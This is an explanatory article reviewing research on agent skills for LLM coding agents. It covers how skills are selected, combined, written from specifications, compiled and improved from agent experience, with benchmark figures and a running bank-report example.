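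The average loss is modest, partly because the agents ignored the original skill in 30.3 per cent of runs even without a rival. But Yan and colleagues estimate that 23.5 per cent of the skills in public projects are installed alongside another that does the same job. They also had to raise Claude Code's limit on the length of the skill list, because the default limit would have left at least one of the two descriptions out of nearly all the lists shown to Opus 5. Their results therefore apply to a model that could read both descriptions, which many users' agents can't do.

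The agent almost always chose a skill before it had changed any file, which leaves time to correct the choice. Yan and colleagues wrote a small program that blocked the agent's first attempt to open the rival skill and pointed it to the original. The agent switched in 96 per cent of 179 cases, and across all runs it met the original skill's requirements 9.1 points more often. This method requires someone to decide in advance which skill the agent should use.

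### The reliability of a chain

Suppose the invoice job takes ten steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

At 99 per cent per step, the result would be 0.90.

It is a poor assumption that steps fail independently when their failures share a cause. If a job has ten steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time, between 50 and 95 per cent of jobs will succeed, however the failures are related. The figure is 95 per cent if all the steps fail on the same jobs, such as those with badly scanned invoices. It is 50 per cent if no two steps fail on the same job, because each step then spoils a different 5 per cent.

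A success rate measured with each skill on its own may not hold when an agent uses several skills together. If the other skills' instructions lower the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, a task with ten independent steps would succeed only 35 per cent of the time.

Checks and retries make a chain more reliable. If each attempt at a step has a 95 per cent chance of success, and a test catches every failure and triggers one retry, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and a chain of ten steps with probability 0.975. This is optimistic, since no test catches everything and a model that misreads a bad scan will probably misread it again.

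### Planning and repairing a combination

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GraSP*, combine a planned graph with checks at every step. Their system, developed at Tencent, works as follows.

1. It retrieves skills that match the task and gives extra weight to those that appeared in successful attempts at similar tasks.
2. It estimates how far it can trust this selection. If confidence is low, it abandons the plan and lets the agent choose one action at a time.
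3. A language model proposes which skills to run and with what inputs. The system links two skills if one produces data or a state of affairs that the other needs, or if experience suggests an order. It removes circular dependencies and attaches a test to each skill.
4. It runs the skills in order of dependency, checking beforehand that each skill's conditions hold and afterwards that it had the intended effect.
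5. When a check fails, it tries a local repair. It can correct the skill's inputs, insert a missing earlier step, substitute another skill, change the links, or skip a step whose result already exists. If this doesn't work, it makes a new plan or goes back to choosing one action at a time.

In the invoice job, if the system fails to read the seventh invoice, it might add a text-recognition step before that reading and leave the other readings unchanged.

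Xia and colleagues tested GraSP with eight models on command-line tasks and on simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. On average, it scored 6.9 points out of 100 higher than the best competing method. With DeepSeek V3.2 on familiar household tasks, GraSP scored 80.6 and took an average of 14.5 steps, while an agent with the same skills and memory but no graph scored 74.9 and took 17.2. When a skill's starting conditions didn't hold, local repair recovered 84.2 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for making a whole new plan. Between 13 and 18 per cent of attempts still failed in the end.

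The gains were much smaller on command-line tasks, the closest of the four to what coding agents do. GraSP beat the agent without a graph by less than one point with DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, but the gain was 5.1 points with o4 Mini. GraSP also relies on skills with stated conditions, effects and tests. SKILL.md has no fields for these, so someone would have to add them to existing skills, or a model would have to guess them.

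Zhao and colleagues tested a planner, SkillComposer, on skills in the SKILL.md style. The planner is a small model that selects skills one at a time from a library of 196 until it outputs a stop symbol. This determines which skills to use, how many and in what order. For a request to find flooded river stations in Michigan, the intended sequence is a skill that fetches flood thresholds, then one that downloads water levels, then one that compares the two.

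On 75 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 22.2 per cent of runs with no skills and 29.3 per cent with the whole library in its prompt. It passed 44.0 per cent with the three skills closest to the task in a similarity search, 45.3 per cent with SkillComposer's selection, and 51.1 per cent with the skills that people had assigned to each task. SkillComposer's lead over the similarity search was three runs out of 225, and five with Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the agent a few relevant skills, which fits SkillsBench's finding that two or three focused skills help more than a larger bundle. There is little evidence that predicting the order of skills adds much. SkillComposer also selected exactly the right set of skills for only 20 per cent of 65 real tasks held out of its training.

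Liu and colleagues had the agent rewrite the skills it found. The agent first attempted the task, noted which skills had helped, and combined their useful parts into new skills for that task. When the collection included the task's own skills, Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent after rewriting, while Kimi's fell from 33.5 to 26.7 per cent. When those skills were absent, Claude's pass rate didn't rise (38.4 per cent before, 37.9 after), so rewriting can't replace missing knowledge. The method also requires an extra attempt at every task, and some of Claude's gain may come from that practice and not from combining the skills.

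### Sharing a library among several agents

The company could give each invoice to a separate agent and have another build the spreadsheet. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems of this kind, in which agents share resources but each accesses them through its own harness. The system also needs a common record of progress and failures. Otherwise the spreadsheet agent might add up eleven invoices with no record that processing the twelfth had failed.

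Agents that share a folder may not all use the same skill. A team can store skills in a project so that everyone working on it receives them, but in Claude Code a member's personal skill overrides a project skill of the same name. Yan and colleagues cite a developer who asked for a project's self-improvement skill, got a personal version that targeted an unrelated repository, and noticed only on reading the output. In the researchers' own tests, models still opened the overridden skill's files in 29.2 per cent of runs.

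Agents that can edit a shared library also affect one another's later work. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) describes SkillClaw, which revises shared skills using records of many users' interactions. If one agent learns to handle a supplier's unusual invoice layout, the others can benefit without repeating its mistakes, but a wrong correction reaches all of them just as easily. Li therefore treats tracking the source of each change and being able to undo it as part of running a shared library.

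## How is a skill made from a user's specification?

Suppose someone on a finance team asks an agent to write a skill that will "turn our monthly bank export into a report in house format". The request gives only an input and an output. A model can write a plausible SKILL.md by guessing the rest, but some of the guesses will probably be wrong.

### From a request to a draft

The agent can first ask questions, such as which accounts the bank export covers and what to do with a payment that fits no category. It can often learn more from examples. If the user provides February's export and the report finance approved for that month, the agent can see the date format, the order of the sections and how finance treats refunds, details the user might not have thought to mention. Anthropic recommends running the agent on typical tasks before writing the skill, then designing the skill to address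 the problems it has. If the agent already reads the export correctly but puts payments in the wrong categories, the skill needs to include the company's categories but not instructions for reading the export.

The description might be: "Turns a monthly bank export into a spending report in house format. Use when the user uploads bank transactions or asks for the monthly bank report."

The agent then divides the work between instructions and scripts. A script should read the rows and add up the amounts, because these tasks have one right answer and the model might make a mistake. Deciding whether a payment to an unfamiliar supplier counts as equipment or office costs takes judgement, so it belongs in the instructions, along with guidance on the written commentary. A blank report in house format can go in the assets folder. Anthropic advises authors to make clear whether the agent should run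 a script or read it, since code can also serve as documentation.

### Anthropic's skill-creator

Anthropic publishes a skill, skill-creator, that takes a user through this process and then tests the result. According to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, most people who write skills are experts in their subject, not engineers, and cannot tell whether a skill still works after an edit or a change of model. The *skill-creator* page on the skills.sh registry reproduces the opening of the skill's instructions, which direct the agent to work roughly as follows.

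1. It establishes what the skill should do and writes a draft.
2. It writes a few test prompts and runs them with and without the skill. Separate agents do the runs in parallel, each with a clean context window, so that nothing from one test affects another.
3. During the runs, it drafts measurable checks and explains them to the user.
4. It opens a viewer in the browser, where the user can read the outputs and compare pass rates, running times and token use.
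5. It rewrites the skill in response to the user's comments and any obvious faults in the figures. It repeats the cycle until the user is satisfied, then tries a larger set of tests.

For the bank skill, a test prompt could be "Make the March report from this file", with checks that the total is right and the sections are in order. According to a note on juri.dev, the drafting advice in skill-creator is to explain why a rule matters instead of piling up "must" and "never", and to avoid fitting the skill too closely to a few test prompts.

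Tests can both reveal a fault and locate it. Anthropic's PDF skill used to work poorly on forms that had no fillable fields, because Claude had to place text at exact coordinates without guidance. Tests isolated the problem, and Anthropic fixed it by positioning the new text relative to text already on the page.

To compare two versions of a skill, skill-creator can give their outputs to comparator agents that don't know which version produced which output. It tunes the skill's description separately, using 20 realistic requests, only some of which should activate the skill. For the bank skill, "Can you do the March bank report?" should activate it, and "Make a chart from this payroll export" shouldn't. The agent edits the description for up to five rounds to reduce missed and unwanted activations. Anthropic says that this improved activation for five of its six public document skills, but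 doesn't say by how much, so this is weak evidence.

Anthropic distinguishes skills that let the model do something it otherwise does badly, such as filling in awkward PDFs, from skills that record a team's preferred way of working. Comparing results with and without the skill is a good test of a PDF skill, and if the model starts passing without the skill, the author can retire it. The bank skill mostly records preferences, so the same comparison is a much weaker test. Without the skill, an agent doesn't have the company's format, so even a skill with several wrong rules would probably do better. The user has to check whether the report follows the company's actual practice.

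### MUSE-Autoskill

Skill-creator depends on the user's judgement. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system in which the agent specifies, writes and checks skills itself. When its existing skills aren't enough for a task, the agent writes a short specification of the new skill's purpose, inputs and expected outputs. The system first writes SKILL.md, which fixes the interface, then plans and generates the scripts, resources and tests the skill needs.

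The system checks the skill before adding it to the library. If the package contains tests, the system runs them in a sandbox and registers the skill only if they pass. Otherwise, it relies on trial execution and on feedback from the run that led to the skill. If a check fails, the agent reads the error, patches the package and checks it again.

Lin and colleagues compared MUSE-Autoskill with Codex and Claude Code, using GPT-5.5 as the model in all three. They ran 75 SkillsBench tasks five times each. On another benchmark, SkillLearnBench, they ran all 100 versions of its 20 tasks once each. The table gives scores in per cent.

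| Benchmark and condition | MUSE-Autoskill | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, no skills | 46.95 | 44.80 | 42.43 |
| SkillsBench, human-written skills | 59.67 | 57.58 | 56.15 |
| SkillsBench, self-generated skills | 53.42 | 47.52 | 44.27 |
| SkillLearnBench, no skills | 43 | 39 | 33 |
| SkillLearnBench, human-written skills | 72 | 68 | 63 |
| SkillLearnBench, self-generated skills | 48 | 40 | 37 |

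In the SkillsBench experiment, the agent first attempted each task without a skill. It then made a skill from a successful run, rather than from a user's request, and repeated the same task with it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the gains.

It also limited which skills the agent could write. MUSE-Autoskill produced a usable skill for 47 of the 75 tasks, and the other 28 counted as zero. On those 47 tasks it scored 85.24 per cent with its own skills, 81.17 with human-written ones and 74.92 with none. Without skills, it averaged 46.95 per cent across all 75 tasks, which is almost exactly the average it would get by scoring 74.92 on the 47 and zero on the other 28. So it must have scored essentially nothing on those 28 without skills, and it wrote skills only for tasks it could already sometimes do. The same calculation gives about 24 per cent on the 28 tasks with human-written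 skills, which suggests that people supplied knowledge the agent couldn't find for itself.

Where the agent did succeed, a skill could make it much more reliable. One task, fairly similar to the bank report, was to fill in an Excel workbook with weighted averages while preserving its formatting. The agent scored 20 per cent without a skill and 100 per cent with one that named a suitable Python library, listed the formula patterns and told the agent to recompute the results from the source data. Creating a skill took a median of 364,000 tokens. Using it saved about 80,000 tokens per run compared with having no skill, so it would take about five uses to save as many tokens as were used to create it.

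MUSE-Autoskill's skills also helped a different agent, Hermes. It scored 37.24 per cent on the 75 tasks without skills, 48.02 per cent with human-written skills and 51.90 per cent with MUSE-Autoskill's.

These results provide little evidence about the value of generated tests. Li lists unit tests as MUSE-Autoskill's method of verifying skills, but only four of its 50 packages (8 per cent) contained any. Ninety per cent of the packages consisted of SKILL.md alone.

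### Compiling documents into skills

The finance team may already have much of what the skill needs in a style guide, a handbook and the bank's documentation for its exports. An agent can look up passages from these documents during a task, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), but it then has to work out the procedure again each time. In *Anything2Skill*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead extract the procedures in advance, which they call compiling knowledge into skills.

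The system divides each document into short passages and records where each one came from. A language model lists the procedures that a passage might contain, then expands each into a draft that states when to use the procedure, when not to use it, its steps, its constraints, the expected output and the supporting text. If the passage doesn't support the procedure, the model should return nothing. The system discards drafts that contain no steps, actions or constraints, because they only state facts.

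The system next combines drafts from the same document that describe the same skill, and compares the result with the existing library. It may add a new skill, add evidence to an existing one, revise, merge or split skills, or discard the new draft. It records each version. If the style guide changed from two decimal places to whole euros, the system could revise the bank skill and record which passage prompted the change.

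Pan and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 mini on two sets of command-line tasks. One used qsv, a program for processing tables, and the other used GitHub's command-line program. The system compiled 179 skills from 110 documents on the GitHub program.

| What the agent received | qsv tasks passed (%) | GitHub tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 81.60 | 64.70 |
| Three retrieved document entries | 95.41 | 76.50 |
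| Compiled skills | 91.95 | 82.30 |
| Both | 98.85 | 94.10 |

The GitHub percentages fit 11, 13, 14 and 16 successes out of 17, after rounding. If there were only 17 tasks, agents with compiled skills completed one more than agents with retrieved documents, and agents with both completed three more than those with documents alone. The qsv figures fit a set of 87 tasks, on which agents did better with the documents than with the skills. The agents that received both also had more material, and Pan and colleagues didn't test whether retrieving more than three entries would have done as well. The results support using compiled skills alongside the original documents, but don't show that the skills can replace them.

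### Compiling a skill for a model and harness

A finished skill can still fail with a particular model or harness. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SkVM*, gave several models a slide-making skill that recommends a JavaScript library, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 with it. Devstral Small, a much weaker model, scored 95 without the skill, using a Python library, but with the skill it mistook the JavaScript library for a command-line program and kept running commands that failed. Using the same skill on a scheduling task, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 in a minimal harness but 0 in OpenCode, where one malformed label made its output unreadable.

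Chen and colleagues treat a skill as source code, and the model and harness together as the processor that runs it. Their system, SkVM, compiles a separate version of the skill for each pairing of model and harness.

1. It breaks the skill's demands down into 26 basic capabilities, such as writing shell commands or following a procedure, each with several levels of difficulty. It uses small tests to measure which levels the model and harness reach.
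2. It rewrites instructions that are too demanding. For a small gap, it adds examples or makes the wording more explicit. For a large one, it looks for another way to do the job. When one model couldn't handle relative file paths, SkVM put full paths into the skill.
3. It writes a script that checks for missing programs and libraries and installs them before the agent starts.
4. It marks steps that can run at the same time.
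5. During use, it revises the skill again after repeated failures and restores the earlier version if the new one does worse. If the model keeps writing nearly identical code, SkVM turns that code into a fixed program and runs it without the model.

The researchers tested SkVM with eight models, three harnesses and 118 tasks, and report that it improved task completion by an average of 15.3 per cent. The original skills made results worse on 15 per cent of tasks, compared with 4.5 per cent for the compiled versions. Weaker models gained most. In the minimal harness, Qwen3-30B did worse with the original skills than with no skill in 11 of 14 categories, and compiling the skills before use raised its average score by 88 per cent. With that model, SkVM's versions also scored 25 per cent higher than versions that Claude Opus 4.6 had improved using skill-creator.

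For stronger models, the main benefit was lower cost, with token savings of up to 40 per cent. Turning repeated code into a fixed program cut the time for one PDF extraction task from more than 10 seconds to less than 0.6. Measuring a model's capabilities cost under ten cents for each of the two small models that Chen and colleagues priced.

Some of the improvement comes from practice rather than from matching the skill to the model in advance, because the later revisions used failures on tasks of the same type as the test tasks. The comparison with a program compiler is also loose, because a language model does much of the rewriting and may produce a different version each time.

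If the finance team switched to a cheaper model, SkVM might add a worked example of the category rules or install a missing spreadsheet library. It wouldn't detect a wrong category rule, because its capability tests measure whether the model can carry out the instructions, not whether the instructions match what the company intended.

### What a specification leaves out

The user who asked for the bank report may not have mentioned that finance excludes transfers between the company's own accounts, because everyone in the department knows it. A skill compiled from documents can have the same gap. If the handbook doesn't mention transfers either, a careful extractor will leave the rule out, and the agent will have to guess whether to count transfers when it writes a report.

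Edge cases are harder to get from the user, who may never have met them. The bank might rename a column or include a pending payment that appears again in the next month's export. The skill's author can't list every case, but can give the agent a general rule for when to stop. A script might stop without producing a report if a required column is missing or a transaction has no recognised category. Without such a rule, the agent may drop the rows it can't read and deliver a report that looks complete but has the wrong total.

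Trying the job in a clean environment exposes some missing steps. Claude Code's /run-skill-generator command gets a software project running from a clean environment, then writes a skill containing the installation commands, settings and launch script that worked. This can catch a library that the author forgot to mention because it was already on their computer. It wouldn't reveal the rule about transfers, because a report that includes transfers still runs without an error.

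The request also doesn't specify permissions. Turning an export into a report requires reading one file and writing another. The user may or may not want the agent to replace last month's report, email the new one to the board or send transactions to an outside service for categorisation. An agent that writes a skill also writes its allowed-tools field, so a user who tests only the finished report could approve tools in advance without having seen the list. If the skill has to fetch the export itself, it needs access to the bank. Anthropic advises authors to use MCP connections for outside services and not to put passwords or access keys in a skill.

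### Tests that share the author's misunderstanding

Suppose the March export contains four transactions: rent of €1,200, supplies for €300, a transfer of €500 to the company's savings account, and a €40 refund. The model writes a script that counts all money leaving the account as spending and reports €2,000. Finance leaves out the transfer and subtracts the refund, so the correct figure is 1,200 + 300 − 40 = €1,460. If the same model then writes a test, it will use the same definition of spending to calculate the expected answer, €2,000, and the script will pass.

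Such a test can still catch a script that crashes, misreads a decimal comma or stops working after a later edit, because the result then differs from what the author intended, but it can't catch a mistake in what the author intended. Anthropic suggests that as models improve, a description of what a skill should do may eventually be enough, and that tests already provide such a description. If so, a wrong expected answer in a test would become part of the skill's definition.

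If the model has a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding the rule and writes its test from the same understanding, 10 per cent of skills pass with the wrong rule. If someone else works out the expected answer, with an independent 10 per cent chance of making the same mistake, the share falls to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The chances are independent only if the second person has another source of information. A second copy of the model, given the same vague request, may well choose the same definition of spending. Blind comparison doesn't solve this, because an agent that doesn't know which version it is judging can still apply the wrong definition to both.

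The February report that finance approved is a better source, because its figures come from the company's practice. If the agent used that report to write the skill, the user should test the skill on another month's report that the agent hasn't seen. The user can also check the transactions against the bank's balances. In March the account should have fallen by 1,200 + 300 + 500 − 40 = €1,960, and if the transactions the script read don't add up to that amount, the script has missed or duplicated something. A report that counts the transfer as spending would still pass this check, so the user needs the approved report as well.

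A separate test can catch faults that an agent's own checks miss, as MUSE-Autoskill's largest failure shows. The agent had to control the temperature in a simulated heating system. It succeeded once with a calibration routine, saved the routine as a skill, and accepted the skill after its own checks. In new runs, random variation in the calibration data sometimes led to unstable settings. On the benchmark's verifier, which the agent hadn't written, the score fell from 80 per cent without the skill to 20 per cent with it. Lin and colleagues recommend human review, adversarial tests and better records of where a skill came from before anyone shares generated skills for high-impact work.

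## How do agents write skills from their own experience?

MUSE-Autoskill is one of many systems that write skills from an agent's own attempts at tasks. Some of the others revise a skill repeatedly. Li collected 2 papers from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026 for a survey of skill libraries that change over time.

### The experience loop

Most of these systems follow some version of the same loop. For the bank report, it could work like this:

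1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, such as last year's twelve reports.
2. The harness saves a *trajectory* of each attempt, which is the full record of the agent's actions and observations.
3. A judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge may be a *verifier*, a test that decides automatically (here, by comparing the totals with those finance approved), or a model that reads the result.
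4. A language model reads the trajectories and extracts a procedure. Successful attempts supply steps that work, and failed ones supply mistakes to avoid.
5. The agent attempts tasks with the draft skill, to test it.
6. If the results are good enough, the system stores the skill in the library.
7. After further attempts, the system revises the skill, merges it with a similar one or deletes it.

Li treats this loop as a form of learning that can leave the model's parameters unchanged. Each change to the library is a learning step, and only changes that pass verification are kept. The later steps all depend on the judge, so if it accepts a report that counts transfers as spending, the system will store that mistake as a procedure.

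### Voyager in Minecraft

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early system of this kind. In Minecraft, GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's surroundings and inventory, then wrote a program to carry it out. Voyager ran the program and returned the game's messages and any errors to GPT-4, which revised the code. If the task was still incomplete after four rounds, the agent moved on to another. Once a second instance of GPT-4 judged a task complete, Voyager saved the program under a description of what it did. For later tasks, it retrieved the five most relevant saved programs, and new programs could call old ones.

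Minecraft suited this method because running a program there soon shows whether it works, whereas a bank report can have the wrong total without producing an error message. When GPT-4 tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in the game, the program stopped with an error. When it tried to make an iron chestplate, a message in the game showed that it needed seven more iron ingots. The critic could also check whether the agent had made a new tool by reading its inventory as text.

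A model, the critic, still made the final decision on whether the agent had completed a task, because Voyager invented its tasks as it went along and nobody had written tests for them. The critic sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had killed a spider.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as competing agents. Without the critic, it found 73 per cent fewer. The critic also decided when the agent should move on to a new task, so the drop isn't purely due to worse skills.

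The library made little difference in making simple tools but a larger one in making advanced tools. An agent without it took an average of 29 rounds to make iron tools, compared with 21 for the full system, and never made a diamond tool. The full system made a diamond tool in only one of three runs.

### Exploring before writing

*SkillSmith* (Jiang, Xie and Tang, 2026) uses a large model to write skills for a small one that runs on the user's own computer. The paper examines 36 failures by the small model, Qwen3.6-27B, and attributes 33 to missing knowledge of the applications it was using. In one case, an application displayed a password as asterisks, and the model searched notes and emails for the password, although its program already held it. Guidance written by hand fixed 26 of the 33.

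A large model that wrote such guidance from the task descriptions alone might invent rules or miss unstated ones, so SkillSmith first has Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the training tasks. An evaluator compares each outcome with the expected one, and Opus writes a report on the attempt, including a shorter way to do the task and any pitfalls. It then groups the reports and extracts lessons from each group. Lessons that recur across groups go into SKILL.md, and the rest go into reference files.

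The small model then attempts the same training tasks with the skill. Opus groups the small model's failures and looks for the cause of each group. The model may not have loaded the right file, the instructions may be wrong or incomplete, or the model may have made a careless mistake. Some failures can't be fixed by changing the text. Opus edits the skill to address the others, keeping SKILL.md within 400 lines and each reference file within 250. After up to five rounds, SkillSmith selects the version with the highest pass rate on the training tasks.

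The researchers tested SkillSmith on AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications such as Gmail and Amazon, and on WorkBench, which consists of office tasks. They randomly chose 180 AppWorld tasks and 207 WorkBench tasks for training and used the rest for testing. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

| Condition | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no skill | 36.3 | 28.1 | 51.1 |
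| Small model, best competing method | 67.3 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Small model, skill before revision | 66.3 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Small model, skill after revision | 78.6 | 74.9 | 89.0 |
| Best large model, no skill | 94.0 | 89.2 | 75.4 |

The best competing method differs between columns. On the normal AppWorld tasks, it was a few worked examples in the prompt. On the challenge tasks, it was a memory of lessons from earlier attempts, and on WorkBench it was Trace2Skill, which revises an existing skill.

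Most of the gain came before any revision. Exploration probably accounts for much of it, because Trace2Skill, which the researchers started from a skill based only on the benchmarks' descriptions, reached just 59.8, 42.9 and 62.8 per cent. However, the two methods also differ in other ways. The small model's lead over the large ones on WorkBench is little evidence of their relative ability, since the large ones had no skill and had to work out the benchmark's conventions themselves.

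Producing the skills cost $88 for AppWorld and $77 for WorkBench. On the normal AppWorld tasks, the skill cut the average number of actions from 36.1 to 9.9. On WorkBench, where tasks were already short, it tripled the amount of text the model processed per task, from 32,600 tokens to 99,800.

### Merging specific skills into general ones

A system that writes a skill after every task soon has many narrow ones. For example, two skills written from different banks' exports may each use one bank's column names. With a merged skill, the agent could first identify the date, amount and payee columns, which would also work for a third bank. But a merged skill that is too general gives little help with any bank's export.

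*SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to handle this trade-off. (The system is unrelated to the planner of the same name by Zhao and colleagues.) The model can create a skill from a trajectory, merge two skills into one, or improve a skill after the agent has tried it. To decide which skills to merge, the system measures how similar their names, descriptions and instructions are and averages the three scores. If a pair's average is above 0.8, a merged skill replaces the two originals. For example, a pair with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 has an average of 0.83, so it is merged. The system starts with the most similar pair and continues until no pair is above the threshold.

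The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 7,000 successful examples of these operations. They included a new skill only if it raised the agent's pass rate on the task by at least 40 percentage points, for example from one success in five attempts to three. Merged and improved skills had to beat the skills they replaced by the same margin, averaged over two tasks. The researchers therefore used a verifier to select the training examples, but in use the model has no verifier and revises skills from trajectories alone.

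Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using the system. It can build a merged library in advance, write and revise a skill for each new task, or start from the library and then revise the chosen skill for the task. They compared it with MemP, which stores procedures extracted from earlier trajectories, on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. These are the scores with Qwen3.5-4B as the agent.

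| Condition | τ²-Bench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 79.5 | 56.6 |
| MemP | 82.0 | 47.4 |
| Merged library, trained writer | 81.0 | 54.7 |
| Skill revised for each task, untrained writer | 82.8 | 56.7 |
| Skill revised for each task, trained writer | 84.8 | 59.1 |
| Library plus revision, trained writer | 85.7 | 59.0 |

The merged library helped little by itself, and on programming problems it gave worse results than using no skill. Nearly all the benefit came from revising a skill for the task at hand. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues report the best round of revision for each setting, and a user without a verifier couldn't tell which round was best.

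A separate experiment supports merging, but only compared with leaving the library unmerged. Merging raised the score from 73.8 to 77.5 on τ²-Bench and from 58.5 to 59.0 on LiveCodeBench. These figures don't match the main results, in which an agent with no skill scored 79.5 on τ²-Bench.

### Finding the instruction at fault

Suppose the bank skill says to exclude internal transfers, but a report includes one. The agent may have ignored the instruction, or it may have followed an instruction that identifies transfers by a code this bank doesn't use. A failed test doesn't show which happened, so it doesn't show whether the skill needs clearer wording or a different rule.

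*Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a measure called coverage, by analogy with the tools that show programmers which lines of code a test has run. After a failed attempt, a model reads the trajectory and labels each of the skill's instructions as followed, not followed or not covered. An instruction is not covered if the situation it addresses never arose. The model doesn't see whether the attempt passed.

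A second agent then investigates why the agent using the skill ignored certain instructions and whether following them would have helped. It also checks whether the instructions that the agent followed are wrong, and looks for guidance that the skill lacks. In the paper's example, a skill said to settle orders in US dollars, but the agent left the total in euros because every order was in euros. The revised instruction says to convert even when all orders share a currency.

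In SkillPlumber, a system by Tan and colleagues, the investigator submits each revision with a hypothesis about the failure and a prediction of what will change, then compares both with the next attempt. The system allows up to five revisions and stops as soon as an attempt passes the benchmark's verifier.

They tested it on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. They compared it with SkillRevise, which diagnoses failures using a stored set of repair principles, and *CoEvoSkills* (2026), which has a second model write tests for the skill's output. All three methods started from the same self-generated skills. The table gives the number of tasks each one solved.

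| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 88 | 85 | 73 |
| First skill, unrevised | 90 | 90 | 71 |
| SkillRevise | 124 | 128 | 105 |
| CoEvoSkills | 123 | not run | not run |
| SkillPlumber | 143 | 146 | 134 |

Part of the gain from revising a skill comes from having more chances to pass, since a task counts as solved if any attempt passes. On the 87 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 35 with the unrevised skill and 59 with SkillPlumber. It solved 51 when Tan and colleagues gave it six attempts at each task with the unrevised skill.

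They also ran the finished skills three more times on the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had initially failed. This is a better test because each skill gets one attempt per run. SkillPlumber's skills passed an average of 22.0 tasks per run, compared with 7.0 for the unrevised skills and 7.3 for SkillRevise's. SkillPlumber had therefore improved the skills, while much of SkillRevise's apparent success on 17 of these tasks came from repeated attempts.

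### Training the model and the library together

In the systems described so far, the agent's model stays fixed while the skills change. *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes both. Its agent is Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and its teacher is a stronger model, OpenAI's o3.

1. The small model attempts tasks, and a simple signal marks each attempt as a success (1) or a failure (0).
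2. The teacher extracts strategies from the successes. From each failure it writes a short lesson on where the attempt went wrong and what the agent should have done.
3. The teacher produces demonstrations of how to use these skills, and the researchers fine-tune the small model on them.
4. The small model then practises by reinforcement learning. It always receives the general skills, along with up to six that are specific to the type of task.
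5. At intervals, the researchers measure its success on validation tasks. Wherever success is below 40 per cent, the teacher reads a sample of failures and adds skills or suggests changes to existing ones.

For step 4, SkillRL uses a method called GRPO. The model attempts each task eight times, and each attempt receives a score relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

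Here Rᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every result equals the mean, so no attempt scores higher than another and the model learns nothing from them. A skill that produces even an occasional success on a hard task therefore lets the model learn from that task.

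SkillRL succeeded on 89.9 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on 72.7 per cent in WebShop, an online-shopping simulation. GRPO without skills reached 77.6 and 66.1 per cent. SkillRL's success rate in ALFWorld fell to 84.4 per cent when the skill library stayed fixed during training, and to 61.7 per cent when raw trajectories replaced the skills.

Much of SkillRL's 12.3-point lead over GRPO in ALFWorld could come from the demonstrations by its teacher, o3, although Xia, Chen and colleagues attribute the whole lead to the skills. Ordinary GRPO doesn't include these demonstrations, and without them SkillRL scored 65.2 per cent, which is worse than GRPO with no skills. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that a reward for completing tasks doesn't separate better skills from a better model. One way to separate them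 would be to run the trained model without its library.

### How much depends on the feedback signal

A deterministic verifier always gives the same verdict on the same output, and an agent can't change that verdict with a persuasive explanation. SkillSmith, SkillPlumber and SkillRL all rely on a fixed test of success. But someone has to write that test, and most office work doesn't have one.

CoEvoSkills fills part of this gap with tests written by a verifier model, which is separate from the model that writes the skill. A skill's score is the share of these tests that its output passes. The skill writer can revise up to 15 times against these tests. It can also consult the benchmark's hidden verifier in up to five rounds, learning only whether the output passed. The system makes its own tests stricter as it runs, because they are useful only as far as they agree with the hidden verifier's.

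In Tan and colleagues' experiment, CoEvoSkills and SkillRevise each recovered 17 of the 52 failed SkillsBench tasks, but when the researchers ran the skills again, those from CoEvoSkills passed 13.0 tasks per run and those from SkillRevise only 7.3. CoEvoSkills requires a skill to pass a set of tests before it reaches the benchmark, which may make it less likely to succeed there by chance. On SkillLearnBench, however, CoEvoSkills recovered 8 of 29 failed tasks and SkillRevise 15. Tan and colleagues had removed the background documents that CoEvoSkills normally gives both of its models, so the original system might do better.

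Self-judgement is the weakest signal when nothing outside the model constrains it. Voyager's critic was a model, but it judged an inventory that the game had produced. *Skills-Coach* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own test tasks from a skill's text. In its "virtual mode", the system runs nothing and estimates success by searching the instructions for keywords such as "error handling" and combining the result with numbers computed from the skill's text. A skill could therefore score higher just by mentioning error handling.

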